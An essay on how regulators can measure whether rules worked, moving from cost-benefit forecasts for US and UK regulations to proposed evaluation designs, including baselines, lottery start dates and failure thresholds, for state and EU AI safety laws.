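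OMB also drew too strong a conclusion about OSHA's ergonomics rule, which was meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work. The rule was overturned in 2001. Within three years, injuries had fallen without it, and the drop was more than 50% larger than the one OSHA had expected the rule to produce in ten years. OMB took this as a strong sign that the rule would have been counterproductive. The drop is good evidence that OSHA's forecast of H0, the injuries without the rule, was much too high, but injuries might have fallen even further with the rule.

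More recent studies give a more mixed picture. Resources for the Future's *Retrospective Analysis of Environmental Regulations* describes seven new studies, some of which found kinds of benefit that officials had left out of their forecasts. An earlier project at the same institute examined 24 regulations and compared forecast and actual benefits for 18 requirements. The forecasts were too high in ten cases, too low in six and accurate in two. Chance could easily produce a ten-to-six split, since a fair coin tossed 16 times would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

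The Cluster Rule was part of that project. Chloroform pollution fell by almost exactly the 99% the EPA had predicted, but several other toxic air pollutants fell by only about half as much as predicted, and small particles did not fall substantially. According to Cropper and colleagues, the EPA had overestimated the rule's additionality because it had not fully allowed for the reductions that many mills had already made under state or voluntary programmes.

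The EPA underestimated the benefits of a programme that limited summer emissions of nitrogen oxides, mainly from power stations, in the eastern and midwestern states. Researchers compared summer with winter and these states with the others, and estimated that the programme prevented about 2,500 deaths a year, more than the EPA had expected. The programme also reduced spending on medicines by about $800 million a year, a benefit the EPA had not included.

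American agencies seem to have overestimated the benefits of their rules more often than they underestimated them. The evidence is too weak to support a standard correction, such as halving every official figure, and almost all of it comes from the United States.

### What makes an estimate uncheckable

Researchers could find these errors because the forecasts were specific enough to be wrong. Many claims about benefits are not. These invented claims about the prescription rule each have a different defect:

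| Defect | Claim | Why an outsider cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed effectiveness | Testing removes 30% of dangerous errors | No study supports the 30%, so there is nothing to repeat |
| Unmeasured baseline | Injuries will fall by half | Nobody counted injuries before the rule |
| No time or place | The rule will prevent 10,000 injuries | This could mean one year in one state or fifty years worldwide |
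| Private data | Company records show 500 averted injuries | Only the company can see the records |
| Fits any outcome | The rule will improve the detection and prevention of errors | A rise in recorded errors would support the first part and a fall would support the second |

An assumed percentage can be most misleading after a rule takes effect. If officials multiply the errors in tested tools by an assumed 30% and report the result as the harm averted, they are repeating the forecast in what looks like an ex post evaluation. They would get the same figure even if the tests were useless.

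Supporters and opponents of regulation accuse each other of these faults, and both may be right. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that official American benefit totals depend heavily on a few assumptions and that the published ranges probably understate the uncertainty. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, criticised three studies hostile to regulation for using undisclosed data and calculations that nobody could repeat. It noted that one was written by someone who had revised agencies' estimates, sometimes by orders of magnitude and almost always in ways that made the rules look worse.

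### Fraud that nobody has counted

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report on their internal financial controls, and requires auditors to check those reports. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (Coates, 2015) includes six case studies, one of which examines how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) assessed its rules under this section.

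The SEC estimated that the managers' reports would cost companies an average of $91,000 a year. It gave no figure for the benefits but listed several, such as detecting fraud earlier and deterring it. Earlier detection would raise the number of frauds discovered and deterrence would lower it, so almost any later trend could count as a success.

The figure is missing because companies hide fraud, so nobody knew how much there was. Coates cites an unpublished study that used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate that about 15% of listed companies commit fraud, at a cost of at least 22% of their value. Multiplying the two gives about 3% of the value of all listed companies, or more than $500 billion. The rules would save $5 billion if they prevented 1% of those losses and $50 billion if they prevented 10%, but there is no reliable evidence on which is closer.

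The SEC's cost figure was at least specific enough to dispute. Critics said it was too low by a factor of 48, because a survey had put the average cost at $4.4 million. But the survey included the auditors' work, which the SEC had explicitly left out, and covered mostly large companies in their first year under the rules. Coates puts the cost of the whole section at closer to $400,000.

### How British regulators arrived at £350 per borrower

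The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) calculated a benefit for its 2011 mortgage reforms, which required lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans even if interest rates rose. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis have called the FSA's work the "gold standard".

The FSA modelled which loans made from 2005 to 2010 were likely to default, and used a graph to judge where the risk began to rise sharply. It concluded that the rules would have prevented about 200,000 defaults, but would also have forced about 530,000 borrowers who could have repaid to take a smaller loan or wait.

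To compare these effects, the FSA used a household survey in which people rated their own well-being. Falling behind on payments lowered well-being much more than missing out on a better home did, so the overall effect was positive even though the rules restricted more good loans than bad ones. To convert well-being into pounds, the FSA compared falling behind on a mortgage with losing a job, which affected people about as much and is easier to express in money because it involves lost income. This gave an average benefit of £350 per borrower, compared with a compliance cost of £120.

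The FSA disclosed many of its judgements and defended some of them. For example, it assumed that borrowers would give up on a purchase if the rules cut their loan by more than 30%, and argued that this was more realistic than a threshold of zero or 100%. It also left out a predicted gain of over £300 million a year in economic output, because the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be negative.

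Coates accepts that each assumption is defensible and that no American financial regulator had produced anything as good. But he considers the result unreliable, because a different choice at any of several steps could change it. He concludes that precise figures for financial rules are "guesstimates", and that courts that demand them encourage agencies to disguise their judgements as calculations.

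*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015), a reply to Coates, argues that he confuses whether regulators should weigh costs against benefits with how uncertain the values are. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to fund more research. The mortgage case gives some support to both sides. Researchers could test the default forecast by comparing loans made under the new rules with similar earlier loans. But default records could not show whether the £350 was right, because that figure also depends on how much a change in well-being is worth.

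### Two assessments of AI rules

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission estimated that a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It described the benefits as fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, but did not put a monetary value on the harm the Act would prevent.

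The Commission had good reasons not to value the benefits in euros, but it could still have forecast effects such as a change in the error rates of recruitment software. In 2021 there was no reliable count of the injuries or unfair decisions that AI systems had caused, and a right not to face discrimination has no market price. A US judge accepted a similar argument in 2013, when he ruled that the SEC did not have to quantify the benefits of a rule that Congress had required for humanitarian reasons.

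The assessment also does not cover the most powerful models. The Commission's proposal contained no duties for general-purpose AI, which legislators added later. EU officials told Wiener and Ribeiro that the Parliament and the Council often amend a proposal significantly without anyone updating the assessment. The 2021 assessment therefore contains no predictions to compare with the effects of the duties that the AI Office has enforced since August 2026.

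California's privacy agency did put a dollar value on some benefits of its rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. The value came from the losses to cybercrime that the rules were expected to prevent. Such a calculation requires a forecast of the losses without the rules and an assumption about the share that they will prevent. If losses start at $10 billion a year and the rules prevent 10% of them, the benefit in ten years' time is $6.2 billion if losses grow by 20% a year, but only $1.6 billion if they grow by 5%. (These figures are invented.)

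The argument for such an assumption is that readers may treat an omitted benefit as zero. But a large figure for cybercrime could make the whole package look well supported, even though fewer stolen passwords would not show that the rules on automated decisions had made those decisions fairer.

California's figure is still easier to check than the Commission's description. The largest businesses must complete their first audits by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. Researchers could compare breaches at audited businesses with breaches at those not yet audited, although the two groups differ in size and audits may uncover breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed.

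### Does asking for numbers favour costs?

Opponents of strict cost-benefit tests argue that costs are easier to count than benefits, so requiring numbers works against safety rules. The Center for Progressive Reform says the usual methods systematically underestimate benefits and overestimate costs. This claim and OMB's finding that agencies tend to overestimate benefits can both be true, because OMB could check only the benefits that agencies had quantified. An agency may exaggerate the number of deaths a rule prevents while giving no figure for its other benefits.

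Government assessments of rules sometimes leave out the benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* (2011) examined a widely cited cost total by the economists Crain and Crain. They had omitted benefits even when the information was readily available, explaining that the government office they were working for had not asked for them. The SEC's later treatment of Section 404 is more troubling. When it postponed the requirements for small companies in 2006 and relaxed them in 2007, it did not mention more fraud as a possible cost. Nobody had quantified the benefit of the rules, so weakening them appeared to have no cost.

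This is a good argument against rejecting every rule whose benefits have no price, but a much weaker one against making predictions, because officials who cannot value a benefit can still say what should change, by how much, where and by when. They could replace a promise of "fewer risks to fundamental rights" with a prediction that by 2030, recruitment systems sold in the EU will reject equally qualified disabled applicants no more than 2% more often than other applicants. Researchers could test this with matched applications. If officials cannot predict the size of the change, they can use break-even analysis to state how large it would have to be to justify the cost.

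A disadvantage of testable predictions is that officials may choose outcomes that are easy to measure or likely to improve anyway, and companies may focus on the test instead of the wider problem. For the 2% target to help show the Act's effect, officials would also need to publish the earlier rejection rates and what they expected to happen without the Act.

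## Designing an AI safety rule so that its benefits can be measured

A legislature or agency that wants to know whether its rule worked has to plan the evaluation while it drafts the rule. Once the rule has taken effect, it is too late to count the incidents that came before it or to randomly choose which companies must comply first.

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, is one of the few regulators that routinely evaluate their own rules. It had completed 92 evaluations when Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, compared it with the EPA, which seldom evaluated individual rules. Lutter thought this was mainly because NHTSA had better data. It could use police crash records to compare new cars with older ones, while the EPA had no such comparison group and could rarely measure how much a single rule improved the air. An AI regulator will have the EPA's problem unless it creates the records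 and the comparison group itself.

### The harm and the causal chain

Drafters should begin by naming the harm they want to reduce and explaining, step by step, how the new duty would reduce it. New York's legislature did part of this in the findings attached to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It acknowledged that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers do not give the public enough consistent information. An evaluator would therefore look for an effect mainly at developers whose earlier disclosures were poor. The legislature also expected incident reports to help the government monitor emerging risks. It did not explain what officials would do with a report or which injuries should become rarer as a result.

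The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Officials could measure quick action by counting the days between the first report of a fault and its repair in every affected system. Public trust is a poor measure for a safety rule because people may trust AI systems more even as the systems become more dangerous.

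Drafters should also state the counterfactual they will use. When the EPA evaluated the Clean Air Act in 1997, it compared 20 years of actual pollution with a hypothetical America without the programmes developed under the Act. It estimated the benefits at about $22 trillion, roughly the net worth of all American households at the time. In the hypothetical America, the air in six metropolitan areas was worse than in Bombay. Lutter considered this baseline dubious. If the EPA had published the baseline in advance, critics could have challenged it before anyone knew the result.

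### Records that begin before the rule

An evaluator needs a baseline, ideally at least a year of incident records from before the rule. The EU's timetable for high-risk systems does not provide one. The reporting duty and the safety requirements for stand-alone systems both apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, so the first official counts will come from systems already under the rules. The EU still has a year to collect a baseline. The Commission has published a draft reporting template and could ask a group of hospitals and employers to start using it now.

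Illinois will have a year of incident reports from before its audits begin, which could serve as a baseline. Developers must report critical incidents from the start of 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) doesn't require them to publish and follow a safety framework, or to be audited, until 1 January 2028. The state's first summary of incidents is due a year after that. It may combine 2027 and 2028 in one total, which would make the baseline unusable, so the agency should publish separate figures for each year. Even with separate figures, the count for 2027 could easily be zero, because Illinois defines an incident as narrowly as California does.

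When a legislature has to change the definition of an incident, officials should classify every incident under both the old and the new definition for a year, so that analysts can compare later counts with earlier ones. Suppose 40 incidents meet the old definition and 100 meet the new one. A later count of 150 under the new definition would correspond to about 60 under the old one, as long as the mix of incidents has not changed much.

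None of these laws requires a record of exposure, meaning how much people use an AI system. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois use the same four items in their reporting systems, and none of the four shows how much people used the model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out what providers must enter in the EU's public register of high-risk systems. The entries include a system's purpose, whether it is on the market and in which countries, but not how many people or organisations use it.

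Regulators could probably collect this information without new legislation. New York's law allows the office that will run it to consider further reporting requirements, which could include hours of agent activity. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must already document how they will monitor their systems' performance after release, and the amount of use belongs in that plan.

### A lottery for the starting date

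If a rule applies to everyone from the same day, evaluators lose the best comparison group. Lutter considered a drastic remedy for pollution rules, in which the government would randomly require some factories to install real controls and others to install useless ones. He pointed out that this contradicts the principle of equal protection, and that companies would lobby for the useless controls because they would be cheaper. A staggered start is milder, since the rule eventually applies to everyone and a lottery decides only who goes first.

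A small trial before the rule takes effect cannot replace measurement afterward. Randomized trials suggested that a third brake light would reduce the relevant injuries and damage by 33%. Once new cars had to have the light, the reduction was less than 5%, probably because drivers paid less attention to the light once it was common, although the benefits still far exceeded the costs. A good first-year result from a required AI test may not last either, because developers may learn to pass the test without making their products much safer.

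NHTSA detected the smaller effect without a lottery. It compared the ratio of rear impacts to other impacts in cars built just before and just after the requirement, because the light could prevent only rear impacts. An AI regulator could use a similar method if it recorded the type of every incident. If a rule requires tests for data leaks, leaks should become rarer relative to failures the tests don't cover. The regulator could make this comparison even after the rule applies to every company.

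### A prediction that can fail

Before the first results arrive, the agency should publish what effect it expects, by when, and what result it will treat as failure. OSHA did not do this for its rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. In 2010 it concluded that the rule had "produced the intended benefits", but Lutter notes that its review gave no figure for how far workers' exposure had fallen. Without a figure or a threshold, it is hard to see what could have led OSHA to conclude that the rule had not produced those benefits.

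Break-even analysis is a sensible basis for the failure threshold. If a rule has to prevent 90 incidents a year to justify its cost, the agency can commit in advance to treating an estimate below 90 as failure. Otherwise, supporters could call a reduction of 20 incidents encouraging, and opponents could call a reduction of 200 too small. The New York and Illinois laws set no such figure, but the agencies that administer them could still publish one.

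### What the state laws will publish

Each of the three states will summarise the incident reports it receives, but will keep the reports themselves out of the public record:

| Law | First official summary | Contents | Individual incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | Anonymised, aggregated information about incidents | Exempt from public-records law |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2028 | The same, with any recommended changes to the law | Exempt from public-records law |
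| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2029 | The same, with any recommended changes to the law | Exempt from public-records law |

All three summaries are annual. California's is due within weeks, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its public register of agency reports, lists the deadline. The Hugging Face breach will probably not appear in California's summary, because the state decided it did not meet SB 53's threshold. The Office of Emergency Services could make the summary more informative, without revealing any trade secrets, by stating how many reports it received, how many it rejected and why.

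Illinois's audits will produce more detail. The auditor must describe whether the developer substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and explain the audit's method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must keep the full version until five years after it withdraws the model. The developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. These rules are good for measuring compliance, but a developer could write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and receive an excellent audit. The reports will therefore provide little evidence of averted harm unless auditors also record how often the safeguards failed.

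The audit rules do not close the gap in evidence that LaRoche found in the state laws. Illinois developers have to keep the audit report and the unredacted versions of what they publish, but not activity logs or records of release decisions.

The three reporting sections give outside researchers no way to see individual reports. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers study confidential tax and health records in secure facilities, and the states could do the same with incident reports. Researchers also need to test the AI systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommended "safe harbours", legal protection for outsiders who evaluate AI models. Without this protection, a company could threaten to sue researchers who find that its safeguards do not work.

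### Reviewers and deadlines

British departments are usually expected to review a new regulation within five years if ministers made it under powers in an existing Act. They assess whether it achieved its aims, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog, examines their assessments. In *How do you know if a regulation worked?* (2026), the committee complains that too many of these reviews "describe what happened, but cannot say why". Setting a deadline for a review does not give the department a comparison group to help it work out what the regulation caused.

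The committee's model of a better evaluation is a study of the 2019 ban on most fees that letting agents in England charged tenants. The economists Jan David Bakker and Nikhil Datta used data on individual lettings and adjusted for other changes. They estimated that tenants saved £376, while landlords lost £74 and agents lost £288. The ban therefore mainly moved money from agents to tenants, with an estimated overall gain of just over £16 million. A chart of fees before and after the ban would not have shown how much of the tenants' savings came from landlords and how much from agents.

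The committee recommends that departments use more regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while adjusting for others. Maureen Treadwell, commenting on the post, objected that the missing step is designing the evaluation before the rule begins. The years after the ban included a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates, and a regression can wrongly include their effects in its estimate of the ban's effect. For AI rules, Treadwell has the stronger argument, because there is no equivalent of the lettings data.

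The EU has set dates for reviewing the AI Act but has not required anyone to measure the harm it prevents. *Article 112*, the Act's review clause as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission's reports due by August 2028 to pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. A public evaluation of the whole Act is due a year later. When the Commission proposes amendments, it must consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, but the clause does not specify any data on them. If the Commission keeps to the original dates, the 2029 evaluation will cover at most 20 months of experience with the postponed duties for high-risk systems.

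The Commission will also judge whether its own AI Office has performed well and needs more powers. Like the American agencies, the Commission has little reason to look for its own mistakes. Lutter adds that senior analysts in those agencies tend to advance by producing work that helps their political leaders. A legislature could avoid this problem by giving a fixed evaluation budget to an audit office or a university team that the regulator cannot dismiss.

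The regulator should also have to act on the result of a review. The EPA once spent ten years reviewing a waste treatment rule and made no changes, perhaps because nobody sent it any comments. If the result meets the failure condition, the regulator should have to amend, withdraw or publicly defend the rule within six months. If the result is inconclusive, it should have to collect the missing data. This would be better than letting the rule expire automatically unless the evaluation is favourable, which would give companies a reason to withhold data, since an inconclusive result would free them from the rule.

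### A plan for testing AI agents

Suppose a state passes a law in spring 2027 that requires companies to test AI agents before release and to report serious incidents. It covers 300 companies whose agents can change records in their customers' computer systems. Most of them build their products on models from a few large developers. The state could evaluate the testing duty like this (all the figures are invented):

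| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | Agents delete, alter or disclose customers' data without permission |
| Outcome | Incidents that cost a customer at least $10,000 |
| Exposure | Hours in which an agent can change a live system |
| Comparison | 150 companies that must test from 1 July 2028, and 150 that must test from 1 July 2029, chosen by lottery |
| Prediction | Testing lowers the rate by 40%, from 20 to 12 incidents per million hours |
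| Failure condition | An estimated reduction of less than 15% |
| First full result | 1 January 2030 |

Every company reports incidents and hours from 1 July 2027, which gives a baseline of one year. The evaluator uses customers' incident reports for the main count, because companies that test their agents may become better at noticing failures. Reviewers don't know which group a company is in when they decide whether an incident qualifies. The comparison covers the year from July 2028, and the evaluator allows another six months for late reports.

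If agents in each group work for 30 million hours in that year, the late group should have about 600 incidents. The early group should have 360 if the prediction is right:

reduction = 1 − (360 / 600) = 40%

One fault can cause many incidents at once, so the results will vary more than if incidents were independent. Even if this quadruples the variance, the 95% confidence interval would be about 22% to 54%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

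The 15% threshold is the reduction in incidents at which the tests break even. If testing costs the early group $18 million and an average incident costs $200,000, the tests have to prevent 90 of the 600 incidents to cover their cost. A rule that really lowered the rate by 40% would have less than a 1% chance of missing this threshold. A rule with no effect would have about an 8% chance of reaching it by luck, which is a reason to repeat the analysis with different data.

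The comparison also accounts for additionality, because companies in the late group can still test their agents voluntarily. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of the legal duty rather than of testing in general. The estimate will be too low if late companies start testing early to prepare for their own deadline, or if a company in the early group finds a flaw in an underlying model and the model's developer fixes it for everyone.

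The plan cannot measure the effect of the reporting duty, because that duty applies to everyone from the start. It also cannot show whether the law prevents catastrophes, or how well testing works at the few developers that make the underlying models. A legislature that wants to answer these questions also needs precursor scores and company records.

By January 2030, companies will have replaced most of the agents in the study. An interim analysis of the first six months could be ready by July 2029, when the late group is due to start. If the prediction is right, the analysis would give a confidence interval of about 13% to 59%. That would be too wide to show whether the tests are worth their cost, but the result could help the state decide whether to change the tests before they become compulsory for everyone.

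### The price of measuring

The late group's customers would go without the law's protection for a year. If the prediction is right, they would suffer 240 incidents that testing could have prevented, at a cost of $48 million. The late group would save $18 million in testing costs, so the delay would cost a net $30 million. If the tests are useless, though, the state can stop imposing them and save all 300 companies $36 million a year. The delay is easier to justify when experts seriously doubt that the tests work and the losses are mainly financial.

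Using a lottery to decide which companies must test their products first is much harder to justify when people could die. As with audits, the state could keep the most dangerous systems, such as agents in hospitals and power stations, out of the lottery and require tests for them immediately. The evaluator would then learn nothing from the lottery about these uses. If there aren't enough qualified testers to examine every product in the first year, some companies have to wait anyway, and a lottery adds no further delay.

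Companies in the early group may complain that they have costs that their competitors avoid. A lottery at least prevents the best-connected companies from getting the later date, and the state could pay part of the early group's testing costs. The state should draw lots separately for large and small companies so that neither the early nor the late group ends up with most of the market.

Usage figures can reveal how well a product is selling, so companies will often regard them as trade secrets. The evaluator needs exact hours, but the public version could give totals for each group. Illinois and New York have a reasonable system for published documents. Developers may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the removed text for five years. Illinois also lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's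 premises without copying it. An evaluator could work under the same conditions.

Some incident reports describe weaknesses that attackers could use. This is a good reason to withhold technical details until companies have fixed the weaknesses, but not to withhold the month, the type of incident or the hours of use. Because there are only a few developers, readers may be able to guess which company a figure refers to. In that case, the state could publish combined totals for several categories and let approved researchers see the rest.

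### Insurance claims as a second count

Companies and regulators both have an interest in what the official count shows. Insurers keep a separate record because they pay for losses, which is why the study of California's inspection lottery could use workers' compensation claims instead of employers' logs. These claims work well because nearly all employers must have the insurance and injured workers have a reason to claim. Premiums also depend on payroll, which gives insurers a measure of exposure.

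AI insurance meets few of these conditions so far. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm as well as pay for it. They can charge careless customers more, monitor them or refuse to cover them. But critics have documented cases in which insurers set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to hide information to avoid liability. If insurers encouraged AI companies to hide information, the insurers' records would have the same gaps as the companies' own reports.

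Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that its policyholders own. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. The proposal might improve safety, but it would not provide an independent count of harm, because the developers would own the insurer that kept the records. Catastrophes are also so rare that there might be no claims for decades. The price of insuring against them is a forecast, so regulators should not treat it as a measurement.

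Insurance claims for common losses would be more useful. In the plan for testing agents, the evaluator could ask insurers that cover computer failures and attacks how much they paid for damage caused by agents in each group. If reported incidents fell by 40% but these payments did not, the tests might have changed what people reported more than what the agents did. The comparison would leave out customers without insurance and losses too small to claim, and some claims would take years to settle. Insurers would also have to record whether an AI agent caused each loss and which company supplied the agent, and they would need to start before July 2027 to provide a baseline.
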